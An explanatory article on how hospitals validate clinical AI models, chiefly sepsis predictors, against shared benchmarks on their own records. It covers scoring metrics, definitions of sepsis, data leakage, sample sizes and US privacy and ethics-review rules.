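# How hospitals test AI on their own patient records against shared benchmarks and report only the scores

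## What it means to run a public benchmark on a hospital's own records

A hospital runs a public benchmark locally by taking a published test of medical AI, running it on its own records behind its own firewall and releasing only the scores. Hospitals use AI models to outline tumours on scans, estimate which patients are about to get worse and summarise clinical notes. A model that works well in one hospital can do poorly in another, so a hospital has good reason to test a model on its own patients' records before relying on it. It also has good reason to keep those records to itself, and running the benchmark locally lets it do both.

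Suppose a hospital tests a model that estimates each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is often fatal. The test consists of a document and some code that anyone can download. The document defines the task, which hospital stays count, how to decide afterwards who had sepsis, and how to report the results. The model and the scoring code run inside the hospital's firewall. Hospital staff select the stays that fit the rules and give each a reference label, the correct answer for that stay (here, sepsis or no sepsis). The model estimates a risk for every stay, and the code compares these risks with the labels to produce a table of perhaps ten numbers. Someone at the hospital checks the table and sends it off. The records, the labels and the predictions for individual patients remain at the hospital.

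A shared benchmark is a published test that consists of a task, rules for choosing and labelling cases, scoring code and a reporting format. The benchmark committee writes the benchmark, admits models and sets the rules for releasing results. A model owner is the company or research group that supplies a model, and a site is a hospital or health system that runs the test.

Local validation is the broader practice of measuring a model on the records of a hospital that uses it or may use it. A hospital can do this without a shared benchmark, and vendors now supply tools for it. Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024) describes software from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, that automates data collection and mapping for such tests. Microsoft's *Agentic AI in action* presents a free evaluator that lets hospitals write custom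 tests and run them on their own data. Results from custom tests may not be comparable between hospitals. Federated evaluation addresses this by sending the same models and scoring code to many sites and collecting only the scores.

### What the scores measure

Suppose the hospital runs the sepsis model on 1,000 stays and sets a risk threshold above which the model raises an alert. The figures here are invented.

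| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| No alert | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here only 30 of 125, or 24%. It affects nurses and doctors most directly, since about three in four alerts send them to a patient who does not have sepsis. It also depends heavily on how common the condition is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 11%.

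All three figures change when the hospital moves the threshold, but the AUROC does not. The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 50 patients with sepsis and 950 without it in the table form 47,500 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the model ranked the sepsis patient higher in 40,375 of them. Calculating the AUROC requires the predicted risk for every patient, which the four cells of the table don't contain, and this is one reason the scoring code has to run inside the hospital.

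The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Halving every risk leaves it unchanged, even though a patient whose true risk is 20% would then appear to have a risk of 10%. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, captures this error. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients given a 10% risk will develop the condition.

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a score. The sensitivity of 60% was measured on 50 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. The specificity was measured on 950 patients, so its interval is narrower, about 88% to 92%. If the hospital repeated the test on many new samples of patients, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for chance differences in which patients arrived, and wrong labels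 can move a score far outside it.

### Why a score from elsewhere is not enough

A cheaper alternative is a public test set, a file of labelled past cases that any developer can download. Such files are useful for comparing models early on, but they contain only records from the few hospitals willing to release them, and most hospitals have reasons to refuse. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) lists liability for theft or misuse, privacy law and public suspicion. It adds that the hospital pays up front to prepare the data, while the developer may keep most of any eventual profit. A public file can also end up in the training data of the models being tested. And whoever compiled the file has already decided what counts as a case, perhaps differently from how the hospital's own doctors would.

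The Epic Sepsis Model is the standard cautionary example, although the misleading figure came from the vendor's own testing, not from a public file. Epic developed the first version on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

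In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the university's own hospital. The stays dated from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), and sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63, meaning that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it gave the higher risk score to the patient with sepsis about 63 times in 100. It raised an alert on nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case.

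Much of the gap came from the labels. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had counted patients whose bills recorded sepsis and had dated the onset to when a clinician stepped in, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Such a model can score well by picking up what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US public health authorities and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. He did not accuse Epic of faulty analysis, but said its definition was of little use to a hospital.

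Results from one hospital cannot show how much of the shortfall was due to the definition and how much to its particular patients. Later studies suggest that both matter. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies of the model, one of them with separate results for nine hospitals, and found an AUROC of 0.65, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.70. Chance could explain almost none of the variation between the results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* puts the range across outside validations at 0.47 to 0.83, from slightly worse than random guessing to as good as Epic had claimed. Michigan's result was therefore not a fluke, but another hospital could not have assumed that the model would perform the same way on its own patients.

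This no longer applies to hospitals that have changed versions. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different type of mathematical model and which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. These counts come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

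The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. That threshold was 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or raise many more false alerts.

Some features of the study probably inflate the model's scores. The sepsis label depended partly on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, and doctors were already seeing the model's alerts, although Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch. They also followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count by then, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

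Results also depend on whether the evaluation counts each score or each hospital stay. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. When the researchers evaluated every score from a stay separately, instead of each stay once, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.72 at Michigan and from 0.90 to 0.76 at Emory. A benchmark has to specify choices like these in writing before anyone can compare two hospitals.

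### Evaluation is not training

The four health systems in the 2026 study each ran the analysis separately and pooled only the results, which is federated evaluation on a small scale. MedPerf, an open platform, does this on a larger scale by sending packaged models to hospitals and collecting the scores. Karargyris and colleagues report that a competition on outlining brain tumours used it to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents.

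People often confuse this kind of testing with federated training, in which hospitals build a model together. Each site starts from the same model, uses its own patient records to compute how the model's internal weights should change, and sends those changes to a coordinator. The coordinator merges them and returns a new version, and the process often repeats many times. Each set of changes can contain as many numbers as the model has weights, commonly millions, all derived from patient records, whereas a benchmark score is a single number for, say, 2,000 patients.

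Karargyris and colleagues therefore estimate that evaluation scores carry orders of magnitude less information than training updates, and pose a much lower risk to patients. Evaluation can also run with the network connection switched off, which makes it easier for the hospital to establish exactly what leaves its systems. A score computed on a handful of patients can still reveal something about them. Evaluation also creates a risk for the model owner, who has to place a valuable model on somebody else's computers. A hospital that receives a "federated" proposal should find out whether it is agreeing to training or evaluation.

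### What leaves the hospital under existing arrangements

Several organisations already run, or plan to run, similar schemes, which differ most in what crosses the firewall. MedHELM, a suite of medical tests for language models led by Stanford University, includes private datasets whose holders run the models and release the scores. OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics) is an international research network whose members keep their records in a common format, run the same analysis code and return summary results. Most of its studies concern drugs and diseases, but the method works equally well for risk-prediction models. The text after the table covers the other arrangements, which need more explanation.

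| Arrangement | What leaves the hospital | Patient-level rows? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPerf | Scores for each model | No | In use |
| MedHELM with private datasets | Scores for each model | No | In use |
| OHDSI network studies | Aggregate results: counts and statistical estimates | No | In use |
| TRAIN outcomes registry | Outcomes of AI use; no public list of fields | No, according to the plan | Announced in 2024; no public sign of operation |
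| Assess-AI | One record per examination: scan metadata, AI result, demographics, report text | Yes | In use |
| Healthcare AI Challenge | Clinicians' ratings of model output | Unclear | Preliminary results public |

The Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network (TRAIN) is a consortium of health systems with Microsoft as its technology partner. When TRAIN launched in March 2024, Cleveland Clinic (2024), a member, promised that the network would provide an online portal for registering AI in clinical use, offer tools for measuring results, and help develop a federated national registry of AI outcomes. Members would not share data or algorithms with one another or with third parties. Microsoft's *New consortium of healthcare leaders announces formation of Trustworthy Responsible AI Network* (2024) says that the registry will cover efficacy, safety and "optimization" in real use.

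Since then, TRAIN's visible progress has mostly been in adding members. When it expanded to Europe in 2024, Healthcare Purchasing News' *Healthcare Leaders Expand Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network to Europe* quoted its aims as only "working toward" the portal and the registry. When a hospital group in Leicester and Northamptonshire became the first in England to join, Healthcare Management's *NHS trust group joins European network for responsible use of AI* still described the registry as something for members to develop.

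The closest thing to working software comes from a related project, an open-source system for monitoring AI inside a hospital. Its leader, Peter Embí of Vanderbilt University, also co-wrote *Launching the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Network (TRAIN)* (Embí, Rhew and colleagues, 2025). In an April 2026 talk for a grant programme of the health system Kaiser Permanente, reported in Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*, he said the project had "engaged" with TRAIN and described tracking a model's performance across hospitals as a future capability. If a TRAIN registry were already doing this, he would have had good reason to mention it.

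Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology, is operating and is the clear exception in the table because hospitals send it a record for each examination. The college's *Assess-AI FAQs* list the contents as metadata about the scan, the AI product's result, patient demographics and the text of the radiologist's report, but not the images. The registry's dashboard displays patients' age and sex and details of the scanners, according to the college's *Assess AI Report User Guide*. The report format has included information on the reporting physician since August 2024, according to Bialecki's *Assess AI Ingest Specification Designed Document v3* (2024).

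Before any data leaves the hospital, software there replaces the identifiers of patients, examinations and physicians with codes that only the hospital can trace back, according to the American College of Radiology's overview of the registry. The scan date is the only item the college requires that counts as protected health information, the US legal category for identifiable medical data. Each hospital is responsible for removing names and other identifying details from the report text.

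The college then has a language model read each report and answer a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the brain. It compares the answer with the imaging AI's result and sends the hospital its rate of agreement, alongside national figures and those of similar facilities. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the radiologist and the AI can both miss a small bleed, and in ordinary practice the radiologist may have seen the AI's result before writing the report. But because the college collects patient-level data, it can re-examine doubtful cases, which a benchmark committee that holds only scores cannot do.

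The Healthcare AI Challenge, which the Boston health system Mass General Brigham launched in November 2024, publicly ranks AI models using ratings of their output by clinicians from several institutions. It began with nine models. CIO Dive described the setting as simulated and did not report whose patients supply the cases. In an early round, 113 radiologists made 2,840 blinded evaluations of 117 reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai highlights AI challenge results*. Harrison.ai announced through Business Wire that the radiologists had found 65.4% of its model's chest X-ray reports acceptable, compared with 79.6% of clinicians' reports. Such a ranking can help a hospital choose between products, but the hospital would still have to run a model on its own X-rays to find out how often the model is right there.

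## Writing the common protocol and preparing the records

Before any hospital runs a model, the benchmark committee has to settle every rule that could change the scores. The table gives the rules for an invented sepsis benchmark, the example used from here on. The benchmark uses the Sepsis-3 definition, an international standard from 2016 that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs.

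| Rule | In the example | What a site could decide for itself, and the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical question | Which newly admitted adults will develop sepsis in the next day? | Nothing, since sites would then be running different tests |
| Patients | Adults admitted through the emergency department who do not yet have sepsis | Which months to include, though seasonal illnesses would then differ |
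| Moment of prediction | Four hours after arrival, once per stay | Nothing; a later moment gives the model more information |
| Outcome window | The 24 hours after the prediction | Extra windows, reported separately |
| Reference label | Sepsis-3, computed by the committee's code; doctors check a sample | Which doctors check, though some will be stricter than others |
| Metrics | AUROC, calibration, and sensitivity and positive predictive value at one threshold | An extra local threshold, useful only to that site |
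| Subgroups | Age, sex and ethnicity in fixed categories | Extra local groups, which other sites cannot match |
| Missing data | The model receives the gaps as they stood at four hours | Nothing; filling gaps differently changes what the model sees |

### Patients and timing

The choice of patients can change a score more than the choice of model. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis, so most of them were easy to rank as low risk. A site that included all encounters would therefore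 seem to have a much better model than a site that included only patients admitted from the emergency department.

Choosing when to make the prediction involves a similar trade-off. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, half of the sepsis cases began within 2.9 hours of arrival. The four-hour mark in the example therefore leaves out more than half of the cases, but an earlier mark would come before many blood results were back. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) made their predictions 24 hours after admission for patients in intensive care and excluded anyone who had already had the outcome being predicted. Low blood pressure occurred in 67% of stays overall, but in only 17% after that point.

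Scoring each patient once also avoids the problem seen at Michigan and Emory, where the AUROC depended on whether researchers counted each stay or each score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported a wider gap, with an AUROC of 0.86 per stay and 0.62 when predictions were assessed hour by hour. The per-stay analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for patients without it. Half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. However, with only one score per patient, the benchmark does not measure alerts later in the stay.

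The outcome window also changes the results. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues found that 2% of scores above the alert threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours, and 13% by sepsis at some later point in the stay. Published studies define these windows so differently that their results are hard to combine. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* pooled 22 studies that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead and found an average AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.89 for eight studies with shorter lead times. Predicting further ahead should be harder, so the difference probably reflects how the studies were set up.

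The same exclusion rule can affect sites differently. Excluding early cases without a blood count removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory. Each site should therefore report how many patients each exclusion removed.

### Two hospitals, two meanings of sepsis

No single laboratory test establishes sepsis, so a protocol that specifies only "patients with sepsis" leaves each site to decide how to identify them. One site may use billing codes, which staff usually assign after discharge so the hospital can be paid. Another may search the records for clinical criteria. Wong and colleagues, for instance, required a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics, the first given between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. They also required the patient's SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, to rise by at least two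 points between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

*Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared billing codes with a review of patients' charts. The codes identified 34.4% of severe sepsis cases, and 83.3% of the patients with a code had the condition. Suppose two sites hold identical records of 10,000 stays, 330 of them with severe sepsis, which is the rate the chart review found. Site A uses clinical criteria, which we assume identify all 330. Site B uses codes and flags 137 patients, of whom 114 have severe sepsis. It labels the other 216 patients with severe sepsis as not having it.

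Both sites now run the same model, which flags 60% of all sepsis patients and 10% of everyone else. Among sepsis patients with a code, it flags 80%. These flagging rates are invented, but coded patients tend to be sicker. 42% of them died in hospital, compared with 28% of the patients the chart review identified.

| | Site A: clinical criteria | Site B: billing codes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients labelled as having sepsis | 330 | 137 |
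| Of these, flagged by the model | 198 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 68% |
| Total alerts | 1,165 | 1,165 |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 8% |

Although both sites have the same patients and alerts, Site B would report that the model catches a larger share of cases but raises more than twice as many false alarms per correct alert.

A longer list of codes does not solve this. *Comparing the validity of different ICD coding abstraction strategies*, which used records from a German hospital, found that combining codes for infection with codes for organ failure caught the most cases of severe sepsis but also produced many false positives. Researchers have not agreed on a list. *Differences in reported sepsis incidence according to study design* found studies that used anywhere from one code to more than 1,200. Two hospitals using the same list can still get different results, because coders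 depend on what doctors write. According to *Sepsis in silico*, coders may miss sepsis when the notes mention only the infection. Codes also generally lack a time, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, so Site B could not tell whether a case began inside the 24-hour window.

Clinical criteria are better, but the committee still has to choose among them. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same encounters and model scores.

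| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Median time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 4.1 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | US public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 1.7 hours |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 5.8 hours |

*Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* suggests that a broader definition may include milder cases, which are harder to distinguish from other ill patients. This cannot fully explain the results here, because the Adult Sepsis Event definition has fewer cases than Sepsis-3 but the lowest AUROC. That definition also places onset earliest, so less patient data is available to the model beforehand.

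The protocol has to list every test, code and time limit in a definition, because studies can use the same name for different criteria. Wong and colleagues used the full SOFA score for Sepsis-3, while the study that compared hourly and per-stay results used qSOFA, a much shorter bedside version, under the same name. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* varied only the details of Sepsis-3, and the number of intensive-care admissions available for training ranged from 737 to 1,861.

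### Keeping later information out

Hospitals build test sets from finished records, which include information that nobody had at the time of the prediction. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders cultures, checks the patient's lactate (a blood chemical that rises when tissues lack oxygen) and starts antibiotics. A model that receives this information has the same unfair advantage that Epic's original model got from antibiotics.

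Kamran and colleagues, cited by Dutta and colleagues, found that the AUROC of Epic's original model fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they counted only predictions made before treatment. The new version's AUROC changed less. In the Mass General Brigham data, it hardly changed when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for cultures or antibiotics. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, it fell by 0.03 or less at each of their four health systems.

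The lactate result is harder to interpret. Dutta and colleagues found that the model's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. But its average precision, a summary of positive predictive value across thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the restriction also changed which patients were in the analysis, perhaps leaving mainly those ill enough for a doctor to order the test. A protocol should therefore specify both the cut-off and how the analysis handles patients who never had the order.

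Billing codes do even more damage as inputs than as labels. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict death in hospital using only diagnosis codes from the same admission. The AUROC was above 0.97, largely because the codes included brain death and cardiac arrest. Of 92 published studies that used data from two popular research databases to predict outcomes within a hospital stay, 37 had included diagnosis codes from that same stay as inputs. The effect is smaller when a model has other information. In Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, adding counts of codes assigned at discharge to data from the first 24 hours raised the AUROC from 0.888 to 0.925.

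Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to fix the moment of prediction first and then use only data that the record system had already stored by then. In the four-hour example, suppose a nurse draws blood 3 hours and 40 minutes after arrival and the result reaches the record 45 minutes later. The model must not use that result, because it reached the record after the four-hour mark, even though the nurse drew the blood before it. A "present on admission" flag cannot replace a storage time, because coders add it after assigning the codes.

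Missing values also carry information. Only 13% of the stays that Tertulino and colleagues took from one database had a lactate result in the first 24 hours, compared with 26% in the other. They filled gaps with a typical value and added a marker to show that the test was missing, since a doctor may not have ordered it because the patient seemed well. In a benchmark, the model owner's package should include this step so that every site does it the same way. The sepsis label needs a separate rule for missing values, because if the code treats an unmeasured organ as healthy, a hospital that orders fewer tests will appear to have less sepsis.

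### Common data models and preparation code

Hospitals store their records in different ways, so shared software can read them only after someone translates them into a common format. OMOP, the format that OHDSI's members use, arranges records in standard tables for visits, diagnoses, drugs and measurements, and gives each local code a standard equivalent. FHIR, a standard for exchanging records between computer systems, defines a structure for each kind of item, such as a laboratory result. DICOM is the usual file format for medical scans and stores details of the patient, the scanner and its settings alongside the image.

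Translation can lose detail. A hospital might have separate codes for lactate measured in arterial blood, in venous blood and on a bedside device, and map all three to "lactate". A local code with no standard equivalent stays unmapped, and a search for the standard code will miss it. Translation can also lose times, because FHIR has separate fields for when a measurement applied to the patient and when the result became available, but OMOP's measurement table has only one main time field. If a hospital fills it with the time of the blood draw, the committee's code cannot enforce the rule about stored results. DICOM files often describe the type of scan in free text, which each hospital words differently.

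Some loss of detail is acceptable if it doesn't affect the question being studied. Ramadan and colleagues converted newer diagnosis codes into an older, less detailed system to compare admissions from before and after the change. In the study by Burkhart and colleagues, clinical experts mapped the records of the three health systems to a common format for intensive care. The researchers warn that automated mapping can perform substantially worse than expert mapping. If a site keeps the original codes and times next to the translated ones, it can trace an odd result later.

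The committee should also send out the code that turns translated records into a test set. If each hospital's programmers write this code themselves from the written rules, there will be small differences between their versions. The MedPerf preparation package that Karargyris and colleagues describe has three functions. One converts the hospital's data into the format the models require, another checks for anomalies and corrupted data, and the third computes summary statistics, which the hospital sees and can agree to upload. The benchmark also comes with a working example and public or synthetic sample data.

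Published code makes errors easier to find. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* covered 27 groups of patients, but the available files included the patient-selection script for only one. Outsiders could not confirm that the researchers had handled the other 26 the same way.

For the sepsis benchmark, the checks might look for discharges dated before admission, duplicate stays and inputs stored after the four-hour mark. They should also cover units. A lactate of 2 mmol/L is 18 mg/dL, so reading mg/dL values as mmol/L would make nearly every patient look critically ill. A sepsis rate of 0.2% or 20% should stop the run until someone has investigated. These checks catch gross errors, but a wrong mapping that produces plausible numbers will pass, and only a person comparing the output with patient charts is likely to notice it.

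### Labelling by people

In MedPerf, each hospital labels its own data. Sometimes a test result can supply the label. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, for example, used laboratory values as the standard for seven conditions, including kidney injury and low sodium. But a radiologist has to outline a tumour by hand, and a doctor has to read the notes to decide whether an infection is causing a patient's organs to fail. Such chart review takes time and depends on clinical judgment, as *A novel model to label delirium in an intensive care unit* notes.

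The usual safeguard is double reading, in which two clinicians label each case independently and without seeing the model's output. A third clinician, usually more senior, then settles any disagreements (adjudication). The committee should write the instructions for all three and test them on a few dozen cases before the real labelling starts.

The percentage of cases on which readers agree can be misleading when most patients don't have the condition. Suppose two doctors read the same 200 charts. Both find sepsis in 30, both rule it out in 150, and each finds it in 10 where the other doesn't. They agree on 90% of the charts, but because each found sepsis in 40, they would have agreed on about 136 by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (180 − 136) / (200 − 136), or 0.69. For outlines on scans, a common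 measure is the Dice score, which is twice the area the two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 means they match exactly.

If a chart takes 15 minutes, the two doctors need 100 hours between them for the 200 charts, and the third needs another five. Few hospitals would pay for this across thousands of stays, so it is cheaper to have the code apply the criteria and doctors check a sample. Dutta and colleagues checked 35 records. Even if every label in a sample of that size was correct, the true error rate could still be about 8%, and 35 records drawn at random from all their encounters would include about one case of sepsis. A better sample would contain many positive and borderline cases. Imaging needs similar care, since even the brain-tumour competition that used MedPerf had label errors.

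### How many patients a site needs

The number of patients with the condition limits how precisely a site can measure sensitivity. For a true sensitivity p and n positive cases, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the estimate, so halving its width takes four times as many cases. At a sensitivity of 0.80, the interval is about ±11 percentage points with 50 cases and about ±4 with 400.

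The number of records a site needs depends on the definition of sepsis. At the rates Dutta and colleagues found, a site would need about 14,000 encounters to collect 400 cases under Sepsis-3 and about 34,000 under SEP-1. Subgroups have far fewer cases. The study's smallest racial category, "multiracial or other", had 36 Sepsis-3 cases and 10 SEP-1 cases, and with 10 cases the interval would be roughly plus or minus 25 points. The racial categories also need definitions. Wong and colleagues put patients of Middle Eastern or North African origin under "other", a group that the Mass General Brigham study did not list there.

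Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) set the traditional minimum in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommending at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. In more recent guidance, this is a starting point. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the number of patients needed for each measure and using the largest. For a model that predicts which Covid-19 inpatients will deteriorate, they calculated that estimating the AUROC required 347 patients, but assessing calibration required 949, including 408 who deteriorated. Allowing for 5% of records to be incomplete raised the total to 999.

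Assessing calibration takes many patients because there must be enough at every level of risk. Riley and colleagues simulated studies of 100 patients with a perfectly calibrated model. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from zero to about 30% purely by chance.

A site needs far more patients when the condition is rare. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (Shah, De Wolf and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimating an AUROC of 0.80 to within about 0.05 either way takes 302 patients if half of them have the condition and 4,252 if 1.8% do. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that use a threshold to sort patients. All such calculations depend on a guess about how well the model will perform, and *Bayesian sample size calculations for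 external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Riley, 2025) proposes a way to include the uncertainty in that guess.

TRIPOD+AI, the international reporting guideline for prediction models, requires validation studies to justify their sample size, according to *powerROC* (2025), which describes a free online calculator. A hospital that already has a fixed set of records can use the number of records to calculate how wide its intervals will be before it spends money on preparing the records.

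A strict minimum would exclude many hospitals. Tertulino and colleagues required at least 100 deaths per site for their study of federated training, and only 49 of the 207 US hospitals in their data qualified. A benchmark committee could instead accept smaller sites and publish their wide intervals, as long as it does not rank them individually.

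## Permissions, contracts and oversight

A hospital needs permission before anyone extracts records for the sepsis benchmark, because even opening a patient's chart to label it is a use of that patient's data. In the United States, two sets of federal rules matter most. HIPAA, the health privacy law, governs how hospitals, insurers and their contractors handle identifiable health information. The Common Rule protects the subjects of research that the federal government funds or that an institution has promised to run under the same rules. How these rules apply depends largely on why the hospital is running the test.

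### Quality improvement or research

HIPAA lets a hospital use records without asking patients when the purpose is "health care operations", roughly the business of running a hospital. The current federal regulation (eCFR, *§ 164.501 Definitions*) counts assessing and improving quality as part of these operations, as long as the primary purpose of any resulting study is not to obtain "generalizable knowledge". It defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to develop or contribute to such knowledge.

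The Common Rule defines research in the same words but applies them more broadly. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on research ethics, explains the difference in its *Recommendations on the Interpretation and Application of §_.104(d)(4), the "HIPAA Exemption"*. HIPAA classifies an activity by its primary purpose, whereas the Common Rule treats it as research if any of its purposes is research. The committee's advice is not binding, but if it is right, the same benchmark run can be hospital business under HIPAA and research under the Common Rule. The table applies both tests to three versions of the sepsis benchmark. A hospital's lawyers could reasonably disagree about the middle row.

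| Why the hospital runs the benchmark | HIPAA | Common Rule |
|---|---|---|
| To decide whether to keep its own sepsis model; the scores stay inside | Health care operations | Not research |
| To decide about its own model, and also to add a score to a public leaderboard | Probably health care operations | Probably research, often exempt |
| Mainly to supply the leaderboard with scores for models it has no plans to use | Research, which needs patients' authorisation or a waiver | Research, often exempt |

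Publishing a test's results does not by itself make the test research. HHS, the US health department, says that people publish accounts of non-research projects for many reasons, and that a project can be research even if nobody plans to publish it. It also accepts that hospitals can publish surgeons' infection rates to help patients choose without this being research. A hospital could argue that a leaderboard does the same for hospitals choosing a sepsis model.

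The comparison with infection rates is limited, because an infection rate describes a surgeon or hospital, while a shared benchmark uses common definitions so that people elsewhere can learn about the model. It makes little difference that the score covers only the hospital's own patients. According to official commentary in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, knowledge can be generalizable even when a study uses one organisation's records and the results apply only to the population it serves. SACHRP also warns that a quality review could become research if the hospital analyses the data further to publish findings of public health significance.

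HHS told the director of a national health registry in 2011 that calling a project "quality improvement" does not settle whether it needs ethics review. Local policy can also be stricter than federal law. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a health system's pilot of an AI tool that drafts clinical notes, which went ahead without ethics review. The health system's policy allows this only if a project's sole purpose is to evaluate, improve or maintain a local service. A benchmark test done partly for a public leaderboard would not qualify.

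#### When an ethics board has to review the work

If the run counts as research under the Common Rule, the hospital must next determine whether it involves human subjects, meaning living people about whom the investigators obtain identifiable private information. In the sepsis example, the doctors who check labels against charts can see whose charts they are, so the run involves human subjects. A research team that received only coded records and could not readily work out who the patients were would not be studying human subjects. The Common Rule does not cover patients who have died, but HIPAA still protects their records, which matters here because sepsis is often fatal.

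Many such projects are nevertheless exempt from review by an institutional review board (the US term for a research ethics board). One exemption applies when investigators record the information in a form that does not readily identify anyone, do not contact the patients and do not try to re-identify them. Another covers the "use" of health information that HIPAA already regulates. Under HIPAA, "use" means handling records within an organisation, so a benchmark that runs inside the hospital fits this exemption well. According to SACHRP, a project would usually lose the exemption if it sent the same records to an economics professor in a part of the university that HIPAA doesn't cover.

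Research that is exempt from the Common Rule must still meet HIPAA's requirements. If the main purpose is research, the hospital needs each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from a review board or privacy board. The board must find that the risk to privacy is minimal, based on plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and on written assurances against reuse. It must also find that the research could not practicably be done without the waiver or without identifiable records. A hospital testing AI on thousands of past stays will realistically need the waiver, since many of the patients will have moved or died.

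Where no exemption applies, the review is usually light. SACHRP wrote in *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI research on existing records would probably count as minimal risk and qualify for a waiver of consent. The review board's chair or one other member can then review the study alone. A single board can also act for several hospitals, and the revised Common Rule requires this for most federally funded studies at more than one US site.

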